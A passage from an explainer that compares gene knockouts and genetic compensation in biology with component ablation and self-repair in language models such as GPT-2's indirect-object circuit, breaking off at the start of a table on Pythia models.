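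Even knocking out every pair of genes would miss some backups. Mice have three cyclin D genes, which help cells divide. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that mice missing one of them have minimal defects. Mice missing two increase expression of the third, and have minor defects only in tissues where this increase doesn't occur. In other tissues, every single and double knockout would make these genes look nearly dispensable.

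### When a knockdown does more harm than a knockout

The best-known disagreement between the two methods concerns *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene for a protein in the material that surrounds blood vessel cells. Knocking the gene down with a morpholino causes severe vessel defects, but most mutants look normal. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) injected the morpholino into mutants to find out why. The injected mutants had minor vessel defects or none. If the morpholino caused the defects by poisoning embryos or blocking other genes, it should have harmed the mutants as much as it harmed other embryos.

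The morpholino therefore did most of its damage by blocking *egfl7*, and something protected the mutants. Rossi and colleagues found that the mutants made more of several related proteins, especially the Emilins, while knockdown embryos did not. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (2018) describes another case, in zebrafish muscle, where mutating an actin gene triggered compensation but knocking it down did not.

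Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, ran the same kind of test in fruit flies and got the opposite result. Flies with no working copy of the gene *pkm* developed normally. But when they knocked *pkm* down strongly with RNA interference, which uses a matching RNA to destroy the gene's mRNA, some flies died before adulthood and others fell into their food and got stuck.

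Scanlan and Robin then applied one of the harmful knockdowns to flies that already lacked *pkm*. If compensation had been protecting the mutants, the knockdown should have left them unharmed. In both mutant lines, the share of knockdown flies reaching adulthood did not differ significantly from the share among flies with a normal *pkm* gene. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a little protection, but the knockdown's effect clearly did not depend on *pkm*. The knockdown was probably affecting something other than *pkm* (an off-target effect).

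A common control for off-target effects is to add back the gene's mRNA and check whether the defect disappears, but this control can fail too. Law and Sargent's knockdown of the zebrafish gene *pak4* passed this test. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish* (2014), they found that *pak4* mutants were normal and fertile, and concluded that their earlier knockdown results had been misleading.

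The 80 percent mismatch that Kok and colleagues reported could include both cases like *egfl7* and cases like *pkm*. Telling them apart requires an experiment on each gene, such as giving the knockdown reagent to the mutant, because comparing published defects can't distinguish them.

### From faulty mRNA to more active relatives

The response that protects *egfl7* mutants is called transcriptional adaptation because it changes how much the cell transcribes certain genes (copies them into RNA). The best-supported account of how it works is as follows.

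1. A mutation creates a stop signal too early in the gene, and the mRNA copied from the gene carries the same signal.
2. A ribosome reading the mRNA halts at the early stop.
3. The cell's quality-control machinery recognises the faulty mRNA and breaks it down. This process is called nonsense-mediated decay and relies on a protein named Upf1.
4. Pieces of the mRNA, or molecules made from them, affect genes in the nucleus that have similar sequences.
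5. The cell transcribes those genes more. If their proteins can do the missing protein's work, the organism may look normal.

In this account, the decay of the faulty mRNA starts the response, not the loss of the protein. El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, tested this in zebrafish and mouse cells. Supplying mutants with normal mRNA, from which they could make the missing protein, did not reduce the response. Disabling *upf1* in three kinds of zebrafish mutant slowed the decay of the faulty mRNA and abolished the response. Injecting normal embryos with RNA that lacked its protective cap, and so decayed quickly, made the related genes more active. A version of the RNA that resisted decay had no such effect.

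They then made RNA-less alleles, which produce no mRNA because the promoter, where copying starts, or the whole gene is missing. With no mRNA to decay, these alleles should not trigger adaptation. RNA-less alleles of three zebrafish genes did not increase the expression of related genes. Fish with an RNA-less *egfl7* allele had pronounced vessel defects and a smaller rise in Emilin expression than the original mutants, which looked normal.

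So two knockouts of *egfl7*, both intended to eliminate its function, led to very different conclusions about what the gene does. Kok and colleagues had proposed trusting a morpholino only when it reproduces the mutant's defects. Researchers applying that rule with the original mutant would have rejected the *egfl7* knockdown, even though it correctly indicated that the gene matters for blood vessels. The result of a knockout depends on how the gene's function is removed, just as the result of an ablation can differ between zero and mean ablation.

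It was less clear how mRNA decay, which happens outside the nucleus, could affect genes inside it. In *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026) looked for the connection in mouse cells with a faulty *Actg1* gene. The faulty gene's mRNA decays, and the related gene *Actg2* becomes more active. The team gave these cells a working copy of *Actg1* so that a lack of its protein could not explain the increase. They then knocked out genes across the genome and used a fluorescent label to find the cells in which *Actg2* activity changed.

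Among proteins that bind RNA, ILF3 had the strongest effect. Removing it lowered *Actg2* activity, but only in cells with the faulty *Actg1*. The faulty mRNA still decayed without ILF3, so ILF3 must act after the decay. ILF3 moves between the nucleus and the rest of the cell, and in the *Actg1* mutant cells it gathered on *Actg2* RNA. Artificially bringing ILF3 to a gene's RNA raised that gene's activity.

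To see whether ILF3 matters more widely, the team compared two ways of disabling genes in a line of human cells. Cutting a gene often leaves it producing faulty mRNA, while silencing it prevents the cell from making the mRNA, so only cutting should trigger transcriptional adaptation. With usable data on 84 genes, the team found 754 gene pairs in which cutting one gene raised the other's expression at least 1.5-fold, and at least 1.5 times as much as silencing did. However, silencing raised the second gene's expression more in 2,559 pairs, so a difference between the methods is weak evidence of adaptation by itself.

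Removing ILF3 lowered the activity of most of the candidate genes, and by more than in the comparison groups, which strengthened the case. The team also tested five candidates individually and found that all five became more active after cutting, but none did when UPF1 or ILF3 was missing. Other experiments identified short RNA fragments that could activate the related genes when put into cells, and showed that the match between the two sequences is critical.

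*Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (Xie, Jakutis and colleagues, 2025) describes another group's rival proposal that a protein named Upf3a binds to intact faulty mRNA and helps to switch on the related genes. In one pair of zebrafish genes, that group found that the response needed Upf3a but not Upf1. Xie and colleagues tested whether an early stop signal was necessary by using an enzyme to cut normal *Actg1* mRNA. *Actg2* activity rose, with no mutation and no obvious fall in the *Actg1* protein. This supports decay as a trigger, although the zebrafish result may mean that there is more than one mechanism. A knockdown that works by cutting mRNA can therefore set off the same kind of compensation as a knockout.

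### Where compensation is absent or fails

Transcriptional adaptation probably does not explain why so many yeast deletions are harmless. Giaever and colleagues removed each gene's whole coding sequence, so there was no faulty mRNA to decay. The response also may not be general in yeast. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, studied 282 wild strains in which one of a gene's two copies carried a mutation predicted to cut its protein short. Across 598 such genes, mRNA from the damaged copies was scarcer, as expected from decay, but the researchers found no clear sign that the healthy copy or related genes had become more active to compensate.

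These strains still had one working copy of each gene, so they needed compensation less than full knockouts would. That matters less if mRNA decay is the trigger, because decay also occurs with one damaged copy. In zebrafish, El-Brolosy and colleagues saw a weaker response in animals with one damaged copy of *egfl7* or of either of two other genes. Marszałek and colleagues suggest that such mutations may do yeast too little harm for a dedicated response to have evolved, but they do not rule out that it occurs for a few genes.

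Where transcriptional adaptation does occur, it may cover only some of a gene's functions. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation* (Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared three worm strains with different deletions in *clh-1*, a gene for a chloride channel. In one strain, the activity of a related gene, *clh-4*, doubled. In another, *clh-4* activity fell by about half, and the activity of a second related gene fell by about 70 percent. The third deletion created no early stop signal, and the activity of related genes did not change.

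Worms from the first strain had normal body proportions, while those from the other two were wider and shorter. The third strain also had fewer than half the usual number of offspring. But all three strains were equally insensitive to a touch on the nose. A biologist who had only the first strain would correctly conclude that *clh-1* is involved in touch but have no reason to suspect that it affects body shape.

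A rise in a related gene's activity can also fail to help. Zebrafish that lack *fn1a*, a gene for the protein fibronectin, often have badly malformed hearts. Capon, Maroufidou and colleagues (2025), in *A genetic modifier links integrin α5 to the phenotypic variation*, found that the paralog *fn1b* became more active only in the most severely affected fish. Supplying *fn1a* mRNA brought *fn1b* activity back towards normal, so the loss of the protein seems to be the trigger here. The paralog can help, because injecting extra *fn1b* mRNA at the one-cell stage made the defects milder. But the natural rise may come too late, since the researchers measured it at 72 hours after fertilisation and the heart defects were already visible at 24.

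A few of the mutants looked almost normal without any rise in *fn1b*. Capon and colleagues bred from these fish, and in three generations the share of normal-looking mutants rose from 1.7 to 38.6 percent. They traced the change to the region of *itgα5*, a gene for part of the receptor that cells use to attach to fibronectin. The harm from the knockout therefore depended partly on which version of another gene the fish had inherited.

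## Does deleting a gene predict what altering or inhibiting it will do?

Deleting a gene predicts the effect of an alteration or drug well when it removes all of the protein's functions, but poorly when the protein stays in the cell and behaves differently. Fine-tuning changes a component's weights but leaves it in the network, so it is more like altering a gene than deleting one.

Biologists call the different versions of a gene alleles, and they classify harmful alleles by what happens to the protein's function. A null allele, which a knockout is meant to produce, leaves no function. A partial-loss allele leaves some, because the cell makes less of the protein or a version that works less well. A gain-of-function allele makes the protein do too much or do something the normal protein doesn't do. One mutation can both destroy a protein's usual function and give it a harmful new one.

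### Prion protein and SOD1

PrP is a protein on the surface of nerve cells. In prion diseases, such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, it folds into the wrong shape and makes normal copies do the same. In *Normal development and behaviour of mice lacking the neuronal cell-surface PrP protein*, Bueler, Fischer and colleagues (1992) disrupted the PrP gene in mice and found that they developed and behaved normally for at least seven months. Later studies found subtler abnormalities, according to *Physiological Functions of the Cellular Prion Protein*, but the original knockout mice showed no sign that changing this protein could be fatal.

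Mehra, Bourkas and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent generation of atypical prions in knockin mouse models*, changed a single amino acid in the prion protein, PrP. They first replaced the mouse PrP gene with the version from the bank vole, a rodent whose PrP misfolds easily. Mice with the ordinary vole protein showed no neurological disease in 20 months. About 60 percent of mice whose vole protein carried one of two mutations known from human patients, D178N or E200K, fell ill in that time.

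A shortage of PrP can't explain the illness. The D178N mice had 50 to 60 percent less PrP than mice with the ordinary version, but mice with none at all stay well for months. The E200K mice had about the normal amount and fell ill just as often. When the researchers injected brain extract from sick E200K mice into mice with the ordinary vole protein, all of them became ill, typically after 10 or 11 months. The mutant protein had gained the ability to convert normal PrP.

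A knockout gives one result per gene, but different mutations in a gene can have different effects. *Translatome profiling in fatal familial insomnia implicates TOR signaling in somatostatin neurons* describes mice with either the D178N or the E200K mutation in the mouse's own PrP gene. D178N killed neurons in the thalamus, while E200K most visibly damaged the hippocampus. In Mehra and colleagues' mice, the same two mutations caused nearly the same disease, so a mutation's effect apparently also depends on the rest of the protein.

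The enzyme SOD1 removes superoxide, a reactive by-product of metabolism. Mutations in its gene cause some inherited cases of ALS, a disease that kills the motor neurons controlling the muscles. Researchers at first suspected that losing the enzyme harmed patients. But *Motor neurons in Cu/Zn superoxide dismutase-deficient mice develop normally* (1996) reported that mice without SOD1 had no obvious movement problems at six months, although their motor neurons died more readily after injury. *An emerging role for misfolded wild-type SOD1 in sporadic ALS pathogenesis* recounts that mice given a mutant human SOD1 gene become paralysed and die early even though their own gene is intact.

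Those mice make too much SOD1, about 17 times the normal amount in the most widely used strain, and a similar excess of normal human SOD1 also causes an ALS-like disease. Joyce, Mcgoldrick and colleagues avoided this problem in *A novel SOD1-ALS mutation separates central and peripheral effects of mutant SOD1* (2014) by studying mice with a human ALS mutation, D83G, in their own *Sod1* gene. Mice with two mutant copies had lost 23 percent of the motor neurons counted in the spinal cord by 15 weeks, and the loss then stopped. Mice without SOD1 don't lose these neurons at any age. But D83G also abolishes the enzyme's activity, and as in the knockout, the mutant mice got liver cancer and their nerve endings withdrew from the muscles.

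The total effect of an altered gene can therefore be split in two:

$$\text{altered} - \text{normal} = (\text{null} - \text{normal}) + (\text{altered} - \text{null}).$$

A knockout measures only null − normal, the effect of losing the protein's normal function. That loss seems to be the main cause of the liver cancer. For motor neuron death, the difference is zero, and the whole 23 percent comes from altered − null, the effect of what the mutant protein does.

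### Deleted and inhibited kinases

Many drugs leave a protein in place and block one of its activities. The best-studied examples are inhibitors of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. In *Chemical Genetics*, Knight and Shokat (2007) compared deleting or depleting a kinase with inhibiting it. To rule out effects on other proteins, researchers can enlarge a pocket in one kinase so that it accepts a bulky inhibitor that fits no normal kinase. If the inhibitor does nothing to unmodified cells, its effects on the modified cells must come from the chosen kinase.

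This method showed that partial inhibition can have a different effect from complete inhibition, not just a weaker one. Yeast cells need the kinase Cdc28 to divide. Mutants in which heat disables Cdc28 stop before they copy their DNA. With a low dose of inhibitor, cells copied their DNA and then stopped before dividing it. With ten times the dose, they stopped at the earlier point, like the mutants. The later step probably needs more Cdc28 activity and so fails first.

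The kinase p110γ helps white blood cells respond to inflammation. Mice without it have weaker immune responses, which made it a promising target for anti-inflammatory drugs. But these mice also suffer heart damage when their hearts are under strain. Researchers then made mice with a normal amount of p110γ that had no kinase activity, which is closer to what a drug would do. These mice also had weaker immune responses, but their hearts were normal. This is because p110γ also attaches to another enzyme and activates it, and the heart needs that attachment but not the kinase activity. The knockout correctly predicted the benefit of an inhibitor but wrongly predicted that it would damage the heart.

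Deleting one copy of the gene for the related kinase p110α did not reveal a side effect of inactivating it. Mice with one deleted copy respond normally to insulin, while mice with one inactive copy respond poorly. Deletion also lowers the amount of p85, a partner protein that can restrain insulin signalling, so the balance between the two proteins stays about the same. Inactivating p110α leaves the amount of p85 unchanged.

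Knight and Shokat list eleven kinases for which the two approaches disagree, and they attribute six of the disagreements at least partly to disrupting a protein complex. They chose these kinases because the results differed, so the list can't show how often the approaches disagree.

An inactive protein can also do more harm than a missing one. ATM and DNA-PKcs are kinases that help to repair broken DNA. Mice that lack one of these kinases survive to birth, though with immune defects, but mice that have only an inactive version of it die as embryos (Menolfi and Zha, 2020, *ATM, ATR and DNA-PKcs kinases*). A protein complex called KU brings DNA-PKcs to the broken ends of DNA, and removing KU from the mice with inactive DNA-PKcs saved the embryos. This is strong evidence that the inactive kinase killed them by binding to the broken ends and preventing repair.

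Yamamoto, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Kinase-dead ATM protein is highly oncogenic and can be preferentially targeted*, avoided the embryonic deaths by restricting the change to blood cells. Lymphoma killed 75 percent of the mice with inactive ATM and 56 percent of those with no ATM. In human lymphoma cells with inactive ATM, reducing the amount of the faulty protein undid some of the harm by making the cells less sensitive to a drug that damages DNA.

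### Cdc42 in killer T cells

Killer T cells crawl up to infected or cancerous cells, attach to them and release toxic proteins. The protein CDC42 helps organise the internal skeleton that cells use to move and to direct such releases, so one would expect killer T cells to work badly without it. In *Transcriptional adaptation after deletion of Cdc42 in primary T cells*, Rochussen, Ma and Griffiths (2025) cut the *Cdc42* gene in mouse killer T cells at three places and tested the cells three to five days later. The cells killed cancer cells at least as well as normal T cells did, released more of their contents and crawled about 15 percent faster.

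The researchers then treated normal T cells with CASIN, a chemical that locks CDC42 in its inactive state. The treated cells killed less, released less and moved slightly more slowly. CASIN had no significant effect on cells that already lacked CDC42, so it was acting through CDC42 rather than some other protein.

Daily tests explained much of the contradiction. CDC42 was usually undetectable one or two days after the cut. In one experiment, the edited cells were worse at killing at 66 hours, about as impaired as cells treated with CASIN, but they had caught up with normal cells by 138 hours. In most experiments they recovered sooner and were already outperforming normal cells at about 48 hours. They still had no CDC42, so they must have developed another way to kill.

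By 72 hours, 22 genes had become more active, several of them linked to related signalling proteins or to the release of toxic proteins. Rac1 and RhoA, two relatives of CDC42, were also more active. A Rac1 inhibitor impaired killing more in the edited cells than in normal ones, which suggests that the edited cells had come to rely on Rac1.

Rochussen and colleagues attribute the change to transcriptional adaptation, in which decaying faulty mRNA makes other genes more active. To test this, they cut the promoter of *Cdc42*, which should reduce its mRNA without making it faulty. The three compensating genes they checked did not become more active, and the cells released slightly less than normal. But this cut also removed *Cdc42* less efficiently, so the cells had less to compensate for. They did not test whether blocking mRNA decay prevents the recovery. They also note that cells that adapt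 may multiply faster than those that don't, which would make the population look healthier even if many cells never recovered.

They suggest another reason CASIN did not lead to compensation. Inactive CDC42 still binds to its usual partners, which keeps them from working with Rac1 or RhoA, whereas deleting CDC42 frees them to do so.

The result may not hold for other T cells. *Cdc42 defect reveals insights into microvilli organization and function* reports that both removing and inhibiting Cdc42 weakened signalling, mainly in T cells from the thymus, where they mature. Whether deletion and inhibition have the same effect can therefore depend on the cell, and probably also on how and when the gene is removed.

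### Knockouts that correctly predicted a treatment

The best-known successful prediction in humans involves PCSK9, a protein that circulates in the blood and causes liver cells to destroy the receptors they use to remove LDL cholesterol. People born with disabled copies of the gene have unusually low LDL cholesterol and less heart disease, and are otherwise healthy. Antibodies that block PCSK9 also lower LDL cholesterol and the risk of heart attacks. The prediction worked because the antibodies stop PCSK9 from binding to the receptors, which is how it raises cholesterol. They therefore remove the same function as the mutations, without adding a harmful effect.

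The PrP and SOD1 knockouts revealed little about the effects of mutations, but they were a good guide to the effects of removing the protein, including when a treatment removes the mutant form. Mice without PrP can't catch scrapie, a prion disease of sheep and goats, and Salvesen, Espenes and colleagues (2020) found the same resistance in goats that naturally lack the protein (*Goats naturally devoid of PrPC are resistant to scrapie*). Deleting the gene from the neurons of adult mice early in an infection even reversed some of the damage, according to *From Prion Diseases to Prion-Like Propagation Mechanisms of Neurodegenerative Diseases*. *Adeno Associated Viral Vector Delivered RNAi for Gene Therapy* cites the mild effects of losing SOD1 as a reason to treat ALS by lowering the amount of the protein.

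It is harder to say how often knockouts predict drug effects in general. *Systematic identification of proteins that elicit drug side effects* matched the traits of knockout mice for 89 drug targets to the names of human side effects. This gave 398 pairs of a protein and a side effect, but that number counts the traits that could be translated, not correct predictions. When the researchers checked their own predictions about which proteins cause which side effects, they counted a knockout with the opposite trait as support. This is reasonable for identifying the protein involved, but someone deciding whether to take a drug also needs to know the direction of the effect.

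A knockout can mislead about whether a drug should inhibit or activate a protein, even when the knockout and the drug appear to have the same effect. Deleting one copy of the gene for PPARγ, a protein that promotes the growth of fat tissue, makes mice more sensitive to insulin, which suggests that a diabetes drug should inhibit PPARγ. But Knight and Shokat describe a widely prescribed class of diabetes drugs that activate it. These drugs also improve insulin sensitivity, but they do so by a different mechanism and cause weight gain.

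A knockout can also be uninformative because the animal dies too early. Lexicon Pharmaceuticals knocked out 4,654 mouse genes in a search for drug targets. *Predicting human disease mutations and identifying drug targets* (Brommage, Powell and Vogel, 2019) reports that 3,762 of these knockouts produced viable adults with both copies of the gene missing. For the other fifth, the knockout shows that a mouse needs the gene to reach adulthood, but not how an inhibitor would affect an adult.

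### Genes and network components

The comparison of normal, null and altered genes carries over directly to neural networks. Suppose the furniture shop retrains only head 4 of layer 9, and the assistant starts to agree that the shelf will hold 80 kilograms. An engineer can run the same message with the head's output set to zero. Because every other weight is frozen, this gives exactly the same network before and after retraining. If the assistant now corrects the customer, the agreement comes from something the retrained head adds. If it still agrees, losing the head's old output is enough to cause the problem. But altered − null can be measured only after the head has been retrained, so ablation can help explain a side effect even where it could not have predicted it.

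The lesson from Cdc28 also applies to networks, where it is easier to put into practice. An engineer can multiply a head's output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 and see which behaviours change at each strength. This would reveal thresholds like the one that made the assistant too agreeable. But it wouldn't show what happens when training also changes the content of the signal.

The two roles of p110γ also have a rough counterpart in attention heads. Zero ablation removes everything a head adds, like deleting the gene. Mean ablation leaves the constant part of the head's output in place, like inactivating the kinase while leaving the protein attached to its partner. If the two ablations give very different results, the constant part may matter, and an engineer could try to preserve it during training.

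The harm done by inactive ATM and DNA-PKcs has no close equivalent in attention heads. The inactive proteins occupy a physical site that other proteins need. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so a useless head does not stop another from adding its own. The most similar effect comes from normalisation, which rescales the whole vector, so a head with a very large output makes the other contributions relatively smaller.

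We also can't use the frequency of harmful mutations to estimate how often fine-tuning will cause side effects. Biologists studied D178N, E200K and D83G because they had been found in patients, so they are not a fair sample of mutations. Mutations also arise regardless of their effects, while gradient descent makes changes that reduce a particular loss. It could be safer than mutation if the training data cover the behaviours that matter, or more dangerous if the data reward a harmful shortcut.

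The largest difference is that cells can adapt to a deletion over time, while an ablated network's weights stay fixed. Killer T cells without CDC42 recovered over several days by changing which genes they used. An ablated network given the same input a week later produces the same result. Its other components change their outputs only because their inputs have changed, which is the basis of self-repair. A network that is pruned and then retrained is a closer match to an adapted knockout. In the earlier example with two interacting weights, deleting one did far less damage when the other could adjust.

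Fine-tuning a whole model resembles a mutation and the slow adjustment to it happening together, because each step changes both a head and the components that use its output. Training only one head leaves the other weights fixed, so the rest of the model can't adjust. Even when every weight can change, the adjustment differs from the one in cells. Transcriptional adaptation can activate related genes whether or not their proteins help, while gradient descent makes only the adjustments that lower the training loss.

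## Why do language models keep working when a component is removed?

Later components often make up for the loss, though usually only in part. When an ablated head stops adding its vector to the residual stream, later components receive a different input, and some of them add more towards the right answer or subtract less from it. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single run of the model, without any change to the weights. A small ablation effect is not always a sign of self-repair, because a flawed experiment can also make an important component look unimportant.

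### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 percent of sentences.

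They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to reduce attention to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers also attend to that name but lower its logit, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

To check for duplicates of the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that used three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5 percent. Other heads now supplied the name, and the team called the eight most influential of them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied "John".

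Gong and colleagues ran a similar test for *Conditional Co-Ablation*, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 11 percent, or 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. Adding up the single ablations would have predicted only about half of that drop, much as single knockouts in yeast fail to reveal synthetic lethality.

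### How large is the repair?

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two numbers. One is the component's direct effect, which is how much its own vector adds to the logit of the right word. They can calculate this because the final stream is a sum. The other is the actual change in that logit when they ablate the component and let everything after it recompute. If nothing else responded, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

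$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the response to a larger ablation. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which in the intact model lower the logit of the word the model is about to choose, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

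Some attention heads also suppress the word the model favours. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 (10.7), which lowers the logit of whatever word the model is currently predicting. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) measured how much this matters in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in IOI sentences, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of that, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14 or so.

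Normalisation can offset the loss of a component even when no other component changes what it does. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head whose output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up every remaining contribution. Suppose the logit is 10 and a head supplies 0.2 of it. Removing the head would leave 9.8, but if the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2 percent, the logit is 9.996 and the head appears to do almost nothing.

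Rushing and Nanda looked for this rescaling in up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. They checked the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across many layers and several models, rescaling made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this figure rough because the ratio is so unstable that they had to cap it between 0 and 100 percent on each token.

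They also traced part of the MLP response to individual neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution in the intact model and cancel less of it after the ablation. In over 40 percent of the cases they examined, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last layer restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. Which neurons respond depends on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

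Self-repair varied widely around these averages. On some tokens the model barely compensated for the loss of a head, and on others it overcorrected and did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Dormant backups or fixed couplings?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, meaning that they have little effect until the name movers fail, and then take over. In one test, the researchers ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads they had identified at their normal outputs, and the margin fell sharply. The repair therefore depends on those heads changing their outputs, but this test can't show whether they switch on or respond gradually.

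In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a later component always responds to an earlier one in a fixed proportion, even in the intact model, and that ablation makes this response visible without switching anything on. A single ablation can't test this, because together with the intact model it gives only two points, and a straight line fits any two points. So they varied the earlier component's signal gradually.

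The main task was to judge statements true or false. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

Imagine a core neuron with an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, favours neither verdict. If a researcher sets the neuron to some value $v$, the dose is

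$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the activation on the statement the model is reading. On the true statement, $\Delta$ is −4. A dose of +1 is therefore the normal activation of 6, a dose of 0 is the neutral value of 4, and a dose of −1 is 2, the activation for the false statement.

Ordinary ablations also give doses on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Setting the example neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which removes the signal for "true" and also moves the neuron twice as far from neutral as the false statement would. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +2 and strengthens the correct signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the reference set is balanced, but individual doses can be far from 0. When Ahmad and colleagues applied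 it to head 9.6, a name mover in GPT-2 small, 40 percent of sentence pairs received doses outside the range from −1 to +1.

For each later component $r$, they measured how much of the verdict margin depended on it at several doses, and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution at the neutral dose, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of its coupling to the core. They call a component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay and passes the core's signal on.

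One neuron in Mistral-7B, for example, has an own value of −0.39 and a $\gamma$ of −0.40. According to the fitted line, it contributes −0.79 to the margin in the intact model, −0.39 at the neutral dose and about 0 when the core's signal is fully reversed. Neutralising the core therefore makes the neuron oppose the verdict less, which raises the margin by 0.40 and can be mistaken for repair.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportions may be different elsewhere in the network.

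They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear, and a curve through the same three points predicted the new doses better. Beyond −1, where the core's signal is stronger than a normal opposite statement would produce, most responses levelled off and the lines no longer fitted. The researchers tested no dose above +1.

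They also tested the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. Head 10.7 had the strongest coupling, with a $\gamma$ of −0.89, and the next strongest was −0.13. Two other backup name movers showed no measurable response. The last head, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that straightened when the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

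The two accounts overlap, because the same head can be both a counterweight and a dormant backup. A head with an own value of 0.13 and a $\gamma$ of −0.13 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.13 once the core is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that the backups they measured respond gradually, but not that every backup is active beforehand. If the response is gradual, a researcher should be able to find a backup by slightly weakening the core instead of removing it. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup name movers also move names in other kinds of text, so even a head that is dormant on one task may regularly contribute to others.

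### Two estimates of the role of normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5 percent of the response they examined, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier estimate of 30 percent. Rushing and Nanda compared the effect of rescaling with the direct effect of the head they had ablated, while Ahmad and colleagues compared it with the change in a later neuron's contribution. Their 4.5 percent was the highest value among three example neurons.

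The interventions also differed. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with the opposite one, while Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text. Removing a signal tends to shorten the final vector, but replacing it with an opposite signal of similar or greater size may not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletion. When Gupta and colleagues deleted heads in GPT-2 XL, normalisation accounted for about 14 percent of the repair. Normalisation therefore probably contributes a small part of self-repair after a deletion, and its share varies with the model and the ablation.

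### Why would a network learn to repair itself?

A deployed model never loses a layer, so self-repair, the ability to keep working after a component is removed, looks like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They speculate that gradient descent sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that keep working when this happens.

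Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. The stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer can improve. If an early head fails to add the name, a later head with the same ability adds the missing name. In support, they found that some heads contributed less when fed their own output, as if the draft already contained what they would add. However, heads that perform certain basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may fit only some tasks.

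### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the IOI margin, then measured how far the margin actually fell. They repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs.

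| Parameters | Direct loss | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held fixed |
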